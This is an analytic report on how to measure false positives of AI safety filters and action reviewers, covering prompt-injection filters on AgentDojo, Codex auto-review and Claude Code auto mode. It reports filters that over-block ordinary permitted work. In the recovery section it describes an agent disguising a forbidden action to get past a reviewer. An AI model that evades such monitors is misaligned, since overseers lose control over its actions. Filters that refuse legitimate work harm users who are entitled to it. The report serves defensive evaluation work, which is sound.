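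Before an agent opens a page automatically, OpenAI checks the page's exact address against public addresses recorded by a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations. An address the crawler has recorded is unlikely to contain anything private from the current conversation, so the agent can open it. Otherwise, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning. The check applies to the pages an agent opens rather than the links it writes, so it reduces utility by leaving sources unread and adding warnings.

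Glean sells AI assistants to companies, and its *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a rule that can keep any link that came from the user or a trusted tool, or that is on a trusted domain. In the strictest setting, a link from a tool must match the tool's version exactly, so an agent can't add private data to it. A looser setting accepts any address on the same domain.

The three approaches would treat links in the web shop's report differently:

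| Link | Approved domains | Exact public address | Exact link from a trusted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's ticket on the shop's own site | Kept if the shop has approved its own site | Warning, because the ticket isn't public | Kept if the ticket tool returned it |
| The tax authority's page | Removed unless someone has approved the site | Opened if the crawler has recorded it | Kept if the search tool returned it |
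| An attacker's address containing Dana's name | Removed, unless it goes through an approved site that forwards visitors | Warning | Removed |

Glean classes a link as "fabricated" if it appears neither in the conversation nor in any tool's output. This rule suits agents that look up their sources, but it can remove real links that a model generates without looking them up. An evaluator should therefore open the removed links before counting their removal as correct. Glean also keeps any link to a site on the trusted list, even if the model made it up.

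Glean never removes certain addresses that agents use inside code, such as those that load a font or identify a file format, because removing them would break the output. It can also log suspicious links without removing them, so a company can count the links it would likely lose before any reader is affected.

There seems to be no published rate of harmless links lost under any of the three approaches.

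### Author names mistaken for personal data

A name detector can easily find "Reyes" in a text, but it's harder to tell whether Reyes is a customer or the author of a cited article. Masking a cited author is a false positive if the policy protects only customers and a correct detection if it covers all names, but the reader may lose the reference in both cases.

No study appears to have measured how often filters mask the names of cited authors. The closest figures come from *Redact or Keep?* (2026), which tested filters on tutoring conversations, including names that could belong either to real students or to the course material. On one platform, a detector's precision on these names was 40.8%, so about six in ten of the names it masked should have been kept. When a model with 31 billion parameters reviewed the detector's choices in context, precision rose to 89.9%, while recall fell from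 96.6% to 89.2%. Smaller reviewing models helped little.

The same detector had a precision of 98.5% on a second platform without any review, so a company can't assume that results for its own references will match those for either set. The names were also deliberately difficult. Precision is the share of masked names that belonged to students, but a citation test should measure the share of author names that the filter masks.

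Filters may also wrongly remove numbers from references. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined 4,648 tutoring messages that a data provider had already redacted. In 3,015 of them (64.9%), reviewers judged that at least one redaction covered something other than personal data. Among messages with supposed phone numbers, the figure was 93.3%. The reviewers had to infer the missing text from context because the provider had not released the originals. A number detector could make similar mistakes with the many volume numbers, page ranges and long identifiers in references.

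Instructions alone may not prevent such mistakes. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 often flagged names from fiction and public news as sensitive, although the researchers had told it not to. Human reviewers checked 150 passages that the model had flagged for containing real people's full names, and judged only 20.7% of the passages sensitive. Current models are much more capable, so this rate is probably out of date.

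### Gemini's RECITATION stop

Google's Gemini models can stop an answer when it resembles published text. The calling software then receives the code RECITATION as the reason. Unlike removing a link, stopping the answer also deprives the reader of everything that would have followed the quotation.

According to Google's documentation, quoted by Halas in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, the model stops because the content "potentially contains copyright violations". Halas was using Gemini to translate their own website, and every source the filter listed was a page on that site. The filter had apparently found a real match, but it couldn't detect that the user owned the text.

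Telling the model that the user has permission may not prevent it from stopping. In *Encountering the finishReason*, developers extracting text from documents told the model that they had permission and described the task as optical character recognition (converting images of text into text), but the output kept stopping.

Some stops recur when developers retry the request. In *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio*, a developer had transcribed a large collection of public recordings without trouble until one file failed on every attempt. Another user reported a stop with a sample recording from a dictionary of American dialects. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, the same question about a developer's own files failed every time.

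The filter's behaviour can also change without warning. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee reports having processed about 24,000 public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, 3,000 of them the day before many documents began to fail. A test run that day would have missed the problem. The prompt had not changed, and the filter listed a patent application as the source.

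When a filter stops an answer, it can also affect the surrounding software. In *finishReason*, Daniel describes a legal assistant that analyses contracts, leases and police reports uploaded by its users. In one case, the model read about 256,000 tokens and wrote 347 before the filter stopped it. According to Google's message, the answer might have resembled copyrighted works. The reply also lacked a field that Daniel's software expected, so it reported a data error instead of the real reason. In *How to translate "finish_reason": 4 from GenerateContentResponse into something meaningful?*, a developer processing papers received only the number 4, which another forum user identified as the code for RECITATION.

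These reports are good evidence that the filter stops legitimate work, but they can't show how often. People post when something fails, and even Martin_Phee doesn't give the number of failed documents. The reports that name a model are about Gemini 1.5 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, both of which Google has since replaced.

People replying on Google's developer forum offered only partial remedies. They told Halas that the filter could not be bypassed and suggested retrying, adjusting the safety settings or raising the temperature so that the model would write more creatively. Martin_Phee was advised to make the prompt as distinctive as possible. More varied wording may be acceptable in a summary, but a quotation or transcript must keep the original words. An evaluator who counts only completed answers would record a remedy as a success even if it changed the quoted words.

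### What a test would need

The missing rates are not hard to measure. A company could test each kind of loss with different material:

| Loss | Test material | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Reports from normal work, with references that someone has checked | Removed links, and claims left without a source |
| Author names | References and customer records that share some of the same names | Masked authors, and references that readers can no longer find |
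| Quotations | Short and long passages from unpublished, self-published, public-domain and copyrighted texts | Stopped answers, and quotations with changed words |

To test how the filter handles names, the web shop could take a report about the customer's ticket and add an invented article by an economist who is also called Dana Reyes. A filter that protects only customers should mask the customer's name and keep the economist's. The test should also include names from many languages and surnames that are ordinary words.

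Programs can count surviving links and compare quotations character by character, but people have to judge whether a claim can still be checked. Each person should see only one version of a report and have a fixed time, perhaps five minutes, to find a source for each claim. Other people should do the same with the unfiltered version, because some sources are hard to find even with every link in place.

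Links to one domain usually pass or fail together under an approved list, so 200 links to ten domains count for little more than ten observations. For rare events such as copyright stops, the *rule of three* says that if none of *n* independent answers fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 answers without a stop, the rate could therefore still be about 1%. Spreading those answers over several weeks could help catch a sudden change like the one Martin_Phee reported.

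## Testing multi-step tasks, where small error rates add up

A filter that makes one mistake in a thousand decisions rarely affects someone who asks a chatbot a single question. But an agent may take 200 actions to finish a task, and a filter that checks each action has 200 chances to make a mistake.

### From one action to a whole task

Let *f* be the chance that the filter wrongly acts on a harmless action. The chance that it leaves the action alone is 1 − *f*. If each decision is independent of the others, the chance that it leaves two actions alone is (1 − *f*)<sup>2</sup>, and for *n* actions it is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In all other cases the filter makes at least one mistake:

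chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A filter with an error rate of 0.1% per action makes at least one error in 18% of tasks that take 200 actions. The table gives the results for other error rates and task lengths.

| False positives per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
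| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

Not every touched task fails, because the agent may find another permitted way to finish. If it recovers from a share *r* of the false positives, only the rest do lasting damage:

chance of at least one unrecovered false positive = 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If the agent recovers from half of the false positives, the 18% falls to about 9.5%, slightly more than half, because a task with two false positives needs two recoveries.

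By the same formula, a filter that intervenes wrongly in fewer than 5% of 200-action tasks can make at most one mistake in about 3,900 harmless actions. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 11,700 independent harmless actions with no false positives.

### Why errors cluster

Filter errors are rarely independent. A filter with fixed rules makes the same mistake every time it processes the same string, so if it mistakes an order number for a payment card number, it will do so in every tool result that contains that order number. After a block, an agent often tries a similar command, which the filter is likely to block too. False alarms are also more common on some subjects than on others.

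Suppose the web shop runs 1,000 tasks of 200 actions each, and its filter makes 200 mistakes, a rate of 0.1%. If the mistakes were independent, they would affect about 181 tasks. If they all fell in ten tasks about payment cards, 20 in each, they would affect only 1% of tasks, but the agent would probably fail all ten. Clustering usually reduces the share of tasks affected and makes recovery harder. In *The Price of Safety*, for example, the reranker's mistakes affected fewer questions than independent mistakes would have. The formula is useful for planning a test, but testers should count the affected tasks directly.

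### AgentDojo: one alarm ends the task

The best-known test of such filters is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives an agent 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a program checks the outcome. In one set-up, a small classifier checked every tool result and stopped the agent if it detected a prompt injection. Even with no attacks, this cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, which the paper attributes to false positives.

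A single alarm ended the task, so the agent could not recover. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AgentDojo task takes 3.49 steps on average. If each step produced one tool result and the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of about 14% per result would explain the whole loss.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and it scored higher on later versions of the test even without a filter. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to how much utility a filter removes today, and it can't serve as a baseline for newer results.

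### Removing only the suspicious text

A filter can delete the suspicious part of a tool result and let the agent continue. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to do this. It reads the user's request and the tool result, removes instructions that don't belong to the task, and copies out the rest. They compared it with other filters on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o and no attacks:

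| Filter | What it does | Benign utility | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.4% | |
| DataFilter | Deletes instructions unrelated to the request | 79.4% | 2.0 |
| PromptArmor | Asks a larger model to find injections, then deletes them | 72.2% | 9.2 |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections with a small classifier | 71.1% | 10.3 |
| DataSentinel | Detects injections with a model trained to be easily misled | 36.6% | 44.8 |

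DataFilter's loss is two of 97 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. If it broke four tasks and fixed two, for example, the 95% interval would run from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 7. DataSentinel's loss is far too large to be due to chance.

The same filters looked almost harmless on AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 single requests that a judge grades by comparing answers. DataSentinel lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues say the drop was small because such simple tasks don't set off false alarms. Another reason is that only 208 of the requests came with data for a filter to check, so DataSentinel had nothing to inspect in about three quarters of the test.

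It matters a great deal whether a filter knows the user's request. An early version of DataFilter that didn't receive the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but by deleting anything that sounded like an instruction. One of the benchmark's emails is a to-do list for the week, made up almost entirely of harmless instructions.

Filters that rewrite text can also add errors. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes removed an injection but then made up the text that followed instead of copying it, or repeated themselves endlessly. Filtering a whole structured tool result at once could break its format, so the software now filters each field separately and then reassembles the result.

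### A sanitiser with "zero" false positives

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar filter, the Sanitizer, which uses a general-purpose model to write a cleaned copy of each tool result. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% on AgentDojo, but GPT-4o's benign utility still fell from 83.0% to 74.1%.

Examples in the paper contradict the reported rate of zero. In one, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the filter marks the harmless bill as unsafe. In another, a user who has moved house gives the agent a new landlord's account number. The agent looks up the user's own account number, and the filter deletes it because it doesn't match the landlord's. The paper does not state which tool results the rate covers, so these cases may not be included.

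The researchers found nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the filter in at least two of three runs. They attribute two to deleted content and seven to mistakes by the agent, since the filter had kept the necessary information. That division is doubtful because random variation in the agent's mistakes should help about as many tasks as it hurts, yet average utility fell by the equivalent of nearly nine tasks. A rewritten result could also be harder for the agent to use even if nothing important is missing. But the margins of error on the two averages overlap, and what appears to be the same combination of models scores 67.7% instead of 74.1% elsewhere in the paper, so much of the difference may be noise.

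A second filter, the Minimizer, removed unnecessary private details from the agent's tool calls. It reduced utility to 70.0% on its own and to 58.4% when combined with the Sanitizer. The combined loss was 24.6 points, slightly more than the sum of the filters' separate losses.

The Minimizer replaced text as well as deleting it. In one task, the agent requested the prices of four hotels from a list it had. The filter replaced their names with the Ritz Paris, the Savoy and two other famous hotels, on the grounds that the user wanted highly rated ones. This edit protected no private details, and it prevented the agent from getting the prices it had requested.

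Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in AgentDojo's grading that can distort measurements of recovery. In one task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The grading program passes the agent only if the colleague's inbox contains exactly one new message. An agent that sends an incomplete summary, notices the problem and sends a correct one therefore fails.

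### What easy tasks hide

AgentDojo's harmless tasks make some filters look better than they would in ordinary work. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. Tool results also rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow, so a filter can delete every instruction it finds and still score well. On a real shopping site, the agent needs to follow third-party instructions such as "Please log in first."

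Li and colleagues built a harder test with 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks, which take 7.1 steps on average and involve about three applications. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and read at least one helpful instruction. ProtectAI and PIGuard, two filters that check tool results for injections, reduced utility to nearly zero.

The tasks' greater length alone can't explain so large a loss. At 14% per tool result, the rough rate estimated for the 2024 detector, about 66% of tasks with 7.1 steps would trigger at least one false alarm. The helpful instructions probably account for much of the rest, because every task contains at least one passage that is especially likely to trigger a filter. Some ordinary tasks contain no such instructions, so the test overstates the loss in ordinary work. *StepGuard* (2026), which checks actions before the tools run, reports utility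 on both this test and AgentDojo, which is a sensible way to cover easy and difficult tasks.

On τ-bench, which simulates conversations between customers and a service agent, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an injection detector cut utility from 51.7% to 6.9%. With the Sanitizer, utility rose to 59.1%, although it had fallen with the same filter on AgentDojo.

Reading web pages may also make a filter on the final answer less accurate. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, applied Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text, to the answers of eight models. Its false-positive rate depended on how the web page reached the model:

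| How the model received the page | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| No page | 7–9% |
| Page text included in the request | 14–18% |
| Agent fetched the page, then answered in the same turn | 21–25% |
| Agent fetched the page in an earlier turn | 15–19% |

These rates do not measure losses on legitimate tasks, because every request in the test asked for something harmful. The paper doesn't define a false positive, but presumably means an answer that its judge had rated as harmless. Before filtering, 24.6% of answers were harmful without a page, compared with 46.4% when the agent fetched one and answered in the same turn. More of the harmless answers may have been borderline in the second case, which would raise the false positive rate even if the filter worked equally well.

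### Removing details from web pages

An agent that uses a website needs many small pieces of each page, and losing one can stop it. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that runs on the user's device and edits pages before they reach a remote model. It works on the *accessibility tree*, the structured list of text, buttons and input fields that screen readers use. A small model scores how sensitive each element is and how necessary it is for the task. The filter then removes unnecessary elements, puts placeholders in sensitive but necessary ones, and leaves the rest unchanged.

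The researchers tested it on 662 combinations of pages and tasks from shopping, Reddit and email. It let through only about 12% of all elements, but these included 94.9% of the elements needed for the tasks and 99.3% of the needed buttons and fields. Exposure of irrelevant sensitive content fell to 10.1% of its original level.

A stricter version deleted sensitive elements instead of using placeholders. It kept only 90.5% of the needed elements and 96.5% of the needed buttons and fields, while exposure hardly changed (9.9%). The difference between keeping 99.3% of buttons and fields with placeholders and 96.5% with deletion matters more when a task needs many of them. If a task needs ten, and losses are independent, all ten remain in 93% of tasks with placeholders but in only 70% with deletion.

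With placeholders, the filter kept every needed element in tasks such as adding a product to a basket or dealing with a password. All the losses occurred in tasks that involved finding or reading information.

Yu and colleagues measured how many elements survived but not how many tasks an agent completed. They also counted an element as kept when a placeholder hid its content. An agent that needs a login code might find the right element but not the code, unless software on the user's device fills it in.

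Placeholders must also stay consistent across steps. *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through*, a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of an agent checking whether a user's login email address matches the one on her billing record. If the filter gives the same address a different placeholder each time, the agent will wrongly conclude that the addresses differ. The post also warns that a team may test its agent on the original data while the live agent receives masked data, in which case the test can't reveal the problem.

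### Recovery after a blocked action

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, recovers from blocked actions. Codex can act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer. Before it does something outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, a separate reviewing agent approves or denies the action. If the action is denied, Codex receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

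OpenAI illustrates the results with a snapshot of its internal use:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, then continued another way | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it saw, or 0.07% of all actions. If denials were independent, 13% of 200-action tasks would have at least one denial, and about 6% would stop to ask the user. The actual shares depend on how the denials cluster.

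The sandbox greatly reduces these numbers, because a task with 200 actions needs only about 14 reviews. If the reviewer checked all 200 actions and had a 1% chance of denying each, about 87% of tasks would have at least one denial. This comparison somewhat overstates the sandbox's benefit, since actions inside the sandbox are usually safer and the reviewer would probably deny fewer of them.

Some of the seven denials were correct, so 0.07% is not a false-positive rate. A correct denial can still delay the user, but preventing that action is the filter's purpose. To measure false positives, someone has to judge whether each denied action was actually permitted. Recoveries also need checking, because an agent might disguise a forbidden action instead of finding a permitted alternative. Counting that as recovery would reward the agent for evading the filter. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for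 such attempts and stop the agent after repeated denials. They report that the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-positive rates for a similar system. In auto mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval of the coding agent's riskier actions. A quick yes-or-no check, tuned to block too much, runs first, and a slower check then re-examines whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false-positive rate was 8.5% for the quick check alone and 0.4% for the two together.

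If errors were independent, the quick check alone would interrupt 99% of tasks with 50 checked actions, compared with 18% for the full system. But in a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

Like DataFilter, the classifier needs the user's request as input. A version given only the agent's tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

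Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to one retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the run. If false positives were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, about one in 79,000 tasks with 200 checked actions would have three in a row. If stops after three denials in a row are noticeably more common than that, the agent is probably repeating a blocked action, or the filter is correctly blocking a series of dangerous ones.

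Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure alone supports neither claim, because it doesn't separate correct denials from false ones or show how the sessions ended. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, independent errors alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions with about 26 checked actions.

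An agent can also recover by asking the user for missing information, but it has to recognise what is missing. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by replacing sentences in a simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]". The effect resembles masking, although the study did not use a safety filter. With 40% of sentences masked, a small model's success on retail service tasks fell from 46.7% to 32.0%.

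In a separate set of booking tasks, the researchers told the agent that replies might be incomplete. It then asked for information five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate changed by less than 2 points. The agent often couldn't tell what was missing, and it flagged as missing about half of the details it had already received. Larger models may do better, but asking more questions doesn't show that an agent has recovered from the masking.

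### What to record for each task

Evaluators should record the same information for each task with the filter on and off, because agents also retry, ask questions and make mistakes without a filter.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the final result is correct, whatever route the agent took |
| Retries | Repeated or replacement actions, and whether the filter permitted them |
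| Time | Total time, including any wait for a person |
| Tokens | Input and output tokens, separately for the agent and the filter |
| Questions to the user | How many the agent asked, and whether the answers helped |
| Wrong results reported as success | Tasks that the agent called complete but the grader failed |

A filter can make a run slower while reducing the total number of tokens. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test, the harmless tasks took 511 seconds without a filter and 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer. Average output tokens per task rose from 303 to 1,675 because the filter had to write out every tool result again. Input tokens fell from 3,764 to 2,036, so the total was about 9% lower. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter, which uses a much smaller model, adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task.

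Wrong results reported as success deserve particular attention, because two filters with the same utility loss can produce very different numbers of them. Suppose the web shop tests two filters on 100 tasks, and the agent completes 79 with each. With the first filter, the agent reports 18 of its 21 failures, so 3 of the 82 results it presents as finished are wrong. With the second, it reports only 3 failures, which leaves the shop to find 18 wrong results among the 97 presented as finished.

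## Measuring false positives in live use

A test before release covers only the tasks its designers thought of and the version of the filter they tested. Live traffic includes other tasks, and filters change. Gemini's copyright filter began stopping the developer's documents after about 24,000 had gone through, which the developer could not have foreseen from an earlier test.

A test can also cover the wrong part of the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. But many complaints after the June 2026 launch were about separate classifiers that check for subjects such as biology and security.

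A company can check a filter in live use in five ways:

1. Run it in shadow mode.
2. Have people judge random samples of what it flagged and what it let through.
3. Let a small group of users work without it, where that is safe.
4. Collect reports and appeals.
5. Rerun a fixed set of harmless cases after every change.

### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, a filter runs on live traffic and the software records its decisions without applying them. This lets a company test a new filter before it can disrupt anyone's work. The company can also test a new version this way while the current one continues to protect users. People then only have to read the cases where the two versions disagree.

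The bias arises because a shadow filter never blocks the agent. Suppose the filter flags the 12th, 13th and 30th actions of a session. If it had been live, the agent would have received a refusal at the 12th action and might have taken another route, so the other two flags might never have occurred. Or the agent might have retried the blocked action five times, adding flags that the shadow log lacks.

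In shadow mode, only the first flag in each session reliably matches what the live filter would have done. Shadow mode therefore estimates reach well but the total number of edits poorly. It can't measure recovery or utility loss.

### Judging a random sample

Suppose the web shop's agents take 100,000 actions in a month and its filter flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers judge 200 of the flagged actions, chosen at random, and find that 140 (70%) were harmless. They also judge 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged actions and find none that the policy forbids. The filter therefore flagged about 700 harmless actions in total:

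false-positive rate = 700 / (700 + 99,000) = 0.70% of harmless actions

The main uncertainty is in the 70%. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n*, the *Wilson interval* is a standard 95% interval that also works for small samples and rare events:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 200, the confidence interval runs from 63.3% to 75.9%. That corresponds to 633 to 759 harmless flagged actions, or a false-positive rate of 0.64% to 0.76%.

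Sampling the flagged actions separately makes the estimate much more precise. A random sample of 1,200 from all 100,000 actions would contain only about 12 flagged ones. If eight of those were harmless, the interval would run from 0.3% to 1.3%, about eight times as wide as with separate sampling for the same amount of reviewing.

The unflagged sample hardly affects the false-positive rate, but the shop needs it to estimate recall. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged actions, or 297, could be forbidden. The filter caught 300 forbidden actions, so its recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%.

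These intervals assume independent actions. If the 200 flagged actions came from 50 sessions, four from each, they would carry less information. With *m* flags per session and a correlation *ρ* between them, the effective sample size is:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the effective sample size from 200 actions to 80 and widen the interval for the false-positive rate to 0.59–0.79%.

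Reviewers may defer to the filter if they know what it decided, so the shop should mix the two samples and hide the filter's decisions. They may also misjudge an action because the record omits context, such as a manager's spoken permission. Mistakes about unflagged actions can distort the results particularly badly. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of unflagged actions forbidden, the shop will conclude that its filter missed 990 actions when it may have missed none.

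Reviewers also need stored records, which can put privacy at risk. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' storage of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to help find false positives.

### A group without the filter

A company can measure how much finished work users lose to the filter by turning it off for a small random group and comparing results. Judging the filter's decisions doesn't show this loss. The company should assign users rather than individual tasks to each group, because someone who has been blocked may word the next request differently even when the filter is off. Since the two groups do different tasks, the comparison needs several times as many tasks as one that runs each task both with and without the filter.

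This is only safe for filters that guard against minor harms. If the filter stops password leaks, the shop could instead have a person review the flagged actions for one group and release the harmless ones. The comparison would measure the loss from false positives but not from delay, because human review also takes time.

Some companies give vetted users looser safeguards, but those users aren't a random sample. Security professionals, for example, do work that looks more suspicious than average, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of the filter with the effect of the work.

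Giving both versions the same tasks avoids this problem. Kelly, on software vendor Waxell's blog, reports results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The 5.1-point gap may include noise, since repeated runs of coding agents often differ by several points. It also excludes any loss from the safeguards Mythos keeps.

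### Reports and appeals

Users often know things that reviewers don't, such as whose system they were working on and why. Their reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of. But a user has to notice the edit, recognise it as a mistake and take the trouble to report it.

Counts of user reports can misrepresent where a filter makes the most mistakes, because some groups report mistakes more often than others. Suppose a filter makes 100 mistakes in security work and 1,000 in biology. If security users report 20% of theirs and biologists report 1%, the company receives 20 reports about security and 10 about biology. Reports can also surge after press coverage without any change in the filter, and some come from people whose requests the filter was right to block.

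### A fixed set of harmless cases

A *regression set* is a collection of cases that developers rerun after every change. For a filter, it should contain both harmless cases that must pass and forbidden cases that must not, because a filter that never acts would get a perfect score on harmless cases alone. Developers can add mistakes that reviewers or users find.

The test set can't be used to estimate the live false-positive rate because it over-represents past failures and developers adjust the filter until the filter passes it. The set also becomes less representative of live use as users take up new kinds of work.

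Each case needs several runs if the filter uses a language model. For example, if a new version blocks a harmless command 20% of the time, a single run will usually miss the fault, while 14 runs have about a 96% chance of catching it.

### The Codex reviewer rollback

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex, which changed the written instructions for the agent that reviews Codex's actions outside the sandbox. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the reviewer then mistook ordinary `git push` commands, which upload code, for data theft, even when the destination was a private project. OpenAI withdrew the change in version 0.144.2 on 13 July. Vaughan quotes the phrase "rolling back a prompting regression" from the release note.

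The note confirms that the new instructions caused a fault, but not which actions the reviewer blocked or how often. The account of what went wrong is plausible but has little evidence behind it. For the blocked uploads, Vaughan cites the release notes for 0.144.0 rather than a user's report. He gives no source for two other examples, in which the reviewer blocked software publishing and scripts that replace passwords.

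The six issue reports that Vaughan (2026) describes in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* don't fill this gap, because they are all about a different filter, a classifier that looks for signs of hacking in the conversation and can hide the answer or switch to a weaker model. One report is dated 11 July, in the middle of the four days when the faulty instructions were in use, so anyone who counted complaints that week could easily have blamed the reviewer for the classifier's mistakes. Vaughan describes the classifier's false positives as still a problem in late August, with words such as "token" and "secrets" among the triggers.

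If the reviewer did block ordinary uploads, several of the five checks could have caught the fault:

| Check | When it could have caught the fault |
|---|---|
| Regression set | Before release, if the set included an upload to a private project |
| Shadow mode | Before release, because programmers upload code often |
| Small group | During a gradual release, by comparing users with the old and new instructions |
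| Judged sample | After release, once reviewers had read enough denials |
| Reports | After release, once users had lost work and complained |

In shadow mode, a person would have had little to read. In OpenAI's snapshot of internal use, the reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it checked. If the new instructions had led it to deny another 2% of requests, a shadow run on 1,000 requests would have produced about 20 new denials. A person could read those in an afternoon and would soon notice the uploads.

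A regression set can catch a block on one of the most common commands in programming, even though, as Vaughan argues, it can't guarantee that a change to written instructions will be an improvement.

An early group of users may not have been enough to catch the fault. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) describes the release as a test version promoted to general use. If the test version already had the new instructions, its users either didn't run into the fault or didn't report it in time. The site's changelog also doesn't mention the reviewer, so a customer who relied on the changelog wouldn't have known there was a filter change to test.

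Customers can still run some of these checks themselves. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer's default policy is public, and Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer. A company could collect harmless requests from these transcripts and rerun them before installing each new version. Codex also reports timeouts separately from denials, so the company can avoid counting timeouts as false positives.

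Users can also approve one retry of a denied action, which the reviewer then reconsiders. These approvals point to likely false positives, but they're a biased sample. Some users will do the action by hand instead, and others will approve a retry when the denial was correct.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" covers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the model's new safety classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They covered security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

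The 5% is the share of sessions with at least one fallback, regardless of how many each session had. It includes correct detections, so it is not a false-positive rate, but it does mean that at most 5% of sessions could have contained a false positive from these classifiers.

Developers can produce more detailed figures for their own use because Anthropic's API returns the category of each refusal. Counts of model switches in the apps can miss some of the filters' effects. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model, so later requests can receive weaker answers without adding to the count. Users can also turn off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's help page, and a block then pauses the conversation without being counted.

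The number of false positives also depends on what the policy is meant to block. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, including many in what it calls a safety margin, which covers requests that are very likely harmless but close to risky subjects. It counts these as false positives. But it still intends to block professional work such as drug design, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon, so honest drug researchers would get the weaker model even if the false-positive rate were zero.

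In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session.

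When an update reduces a filter's interventions, it may remove correct ones as well as false positives. Suppose a filter makes 100 interventions, of which 70 are false, and an update removes 60. If all 60 were false, 10 of the remaining 40 are false. If the update instead removed all 30 correct interventions and 30 false ones, all of the remaining 40 are false. Anthropic's check on harmful requests makes the second outcome unlikely for biology, but measuring how much the filter improved requires judging samples of interventions from before and after the update.

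### Answers limited without notice

At first, Fable 5 also had the hidden safeguard that weakened some answers about building advanced AI systems. According to the original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), its methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback on 11 June, according to the changelog in the current system card.

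Under the original design, most of the five checks would not have worked for anyone outside Anthropic. Users had no fallback to count or report. A customer who ran a regression set might have seen lower scores, but would have needed access to the same model without the safeguard to trace them to it.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, which could still be a large share of the requests in a small field. If work on building advanced models made up 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard could have limited 30% of the requests in that field.

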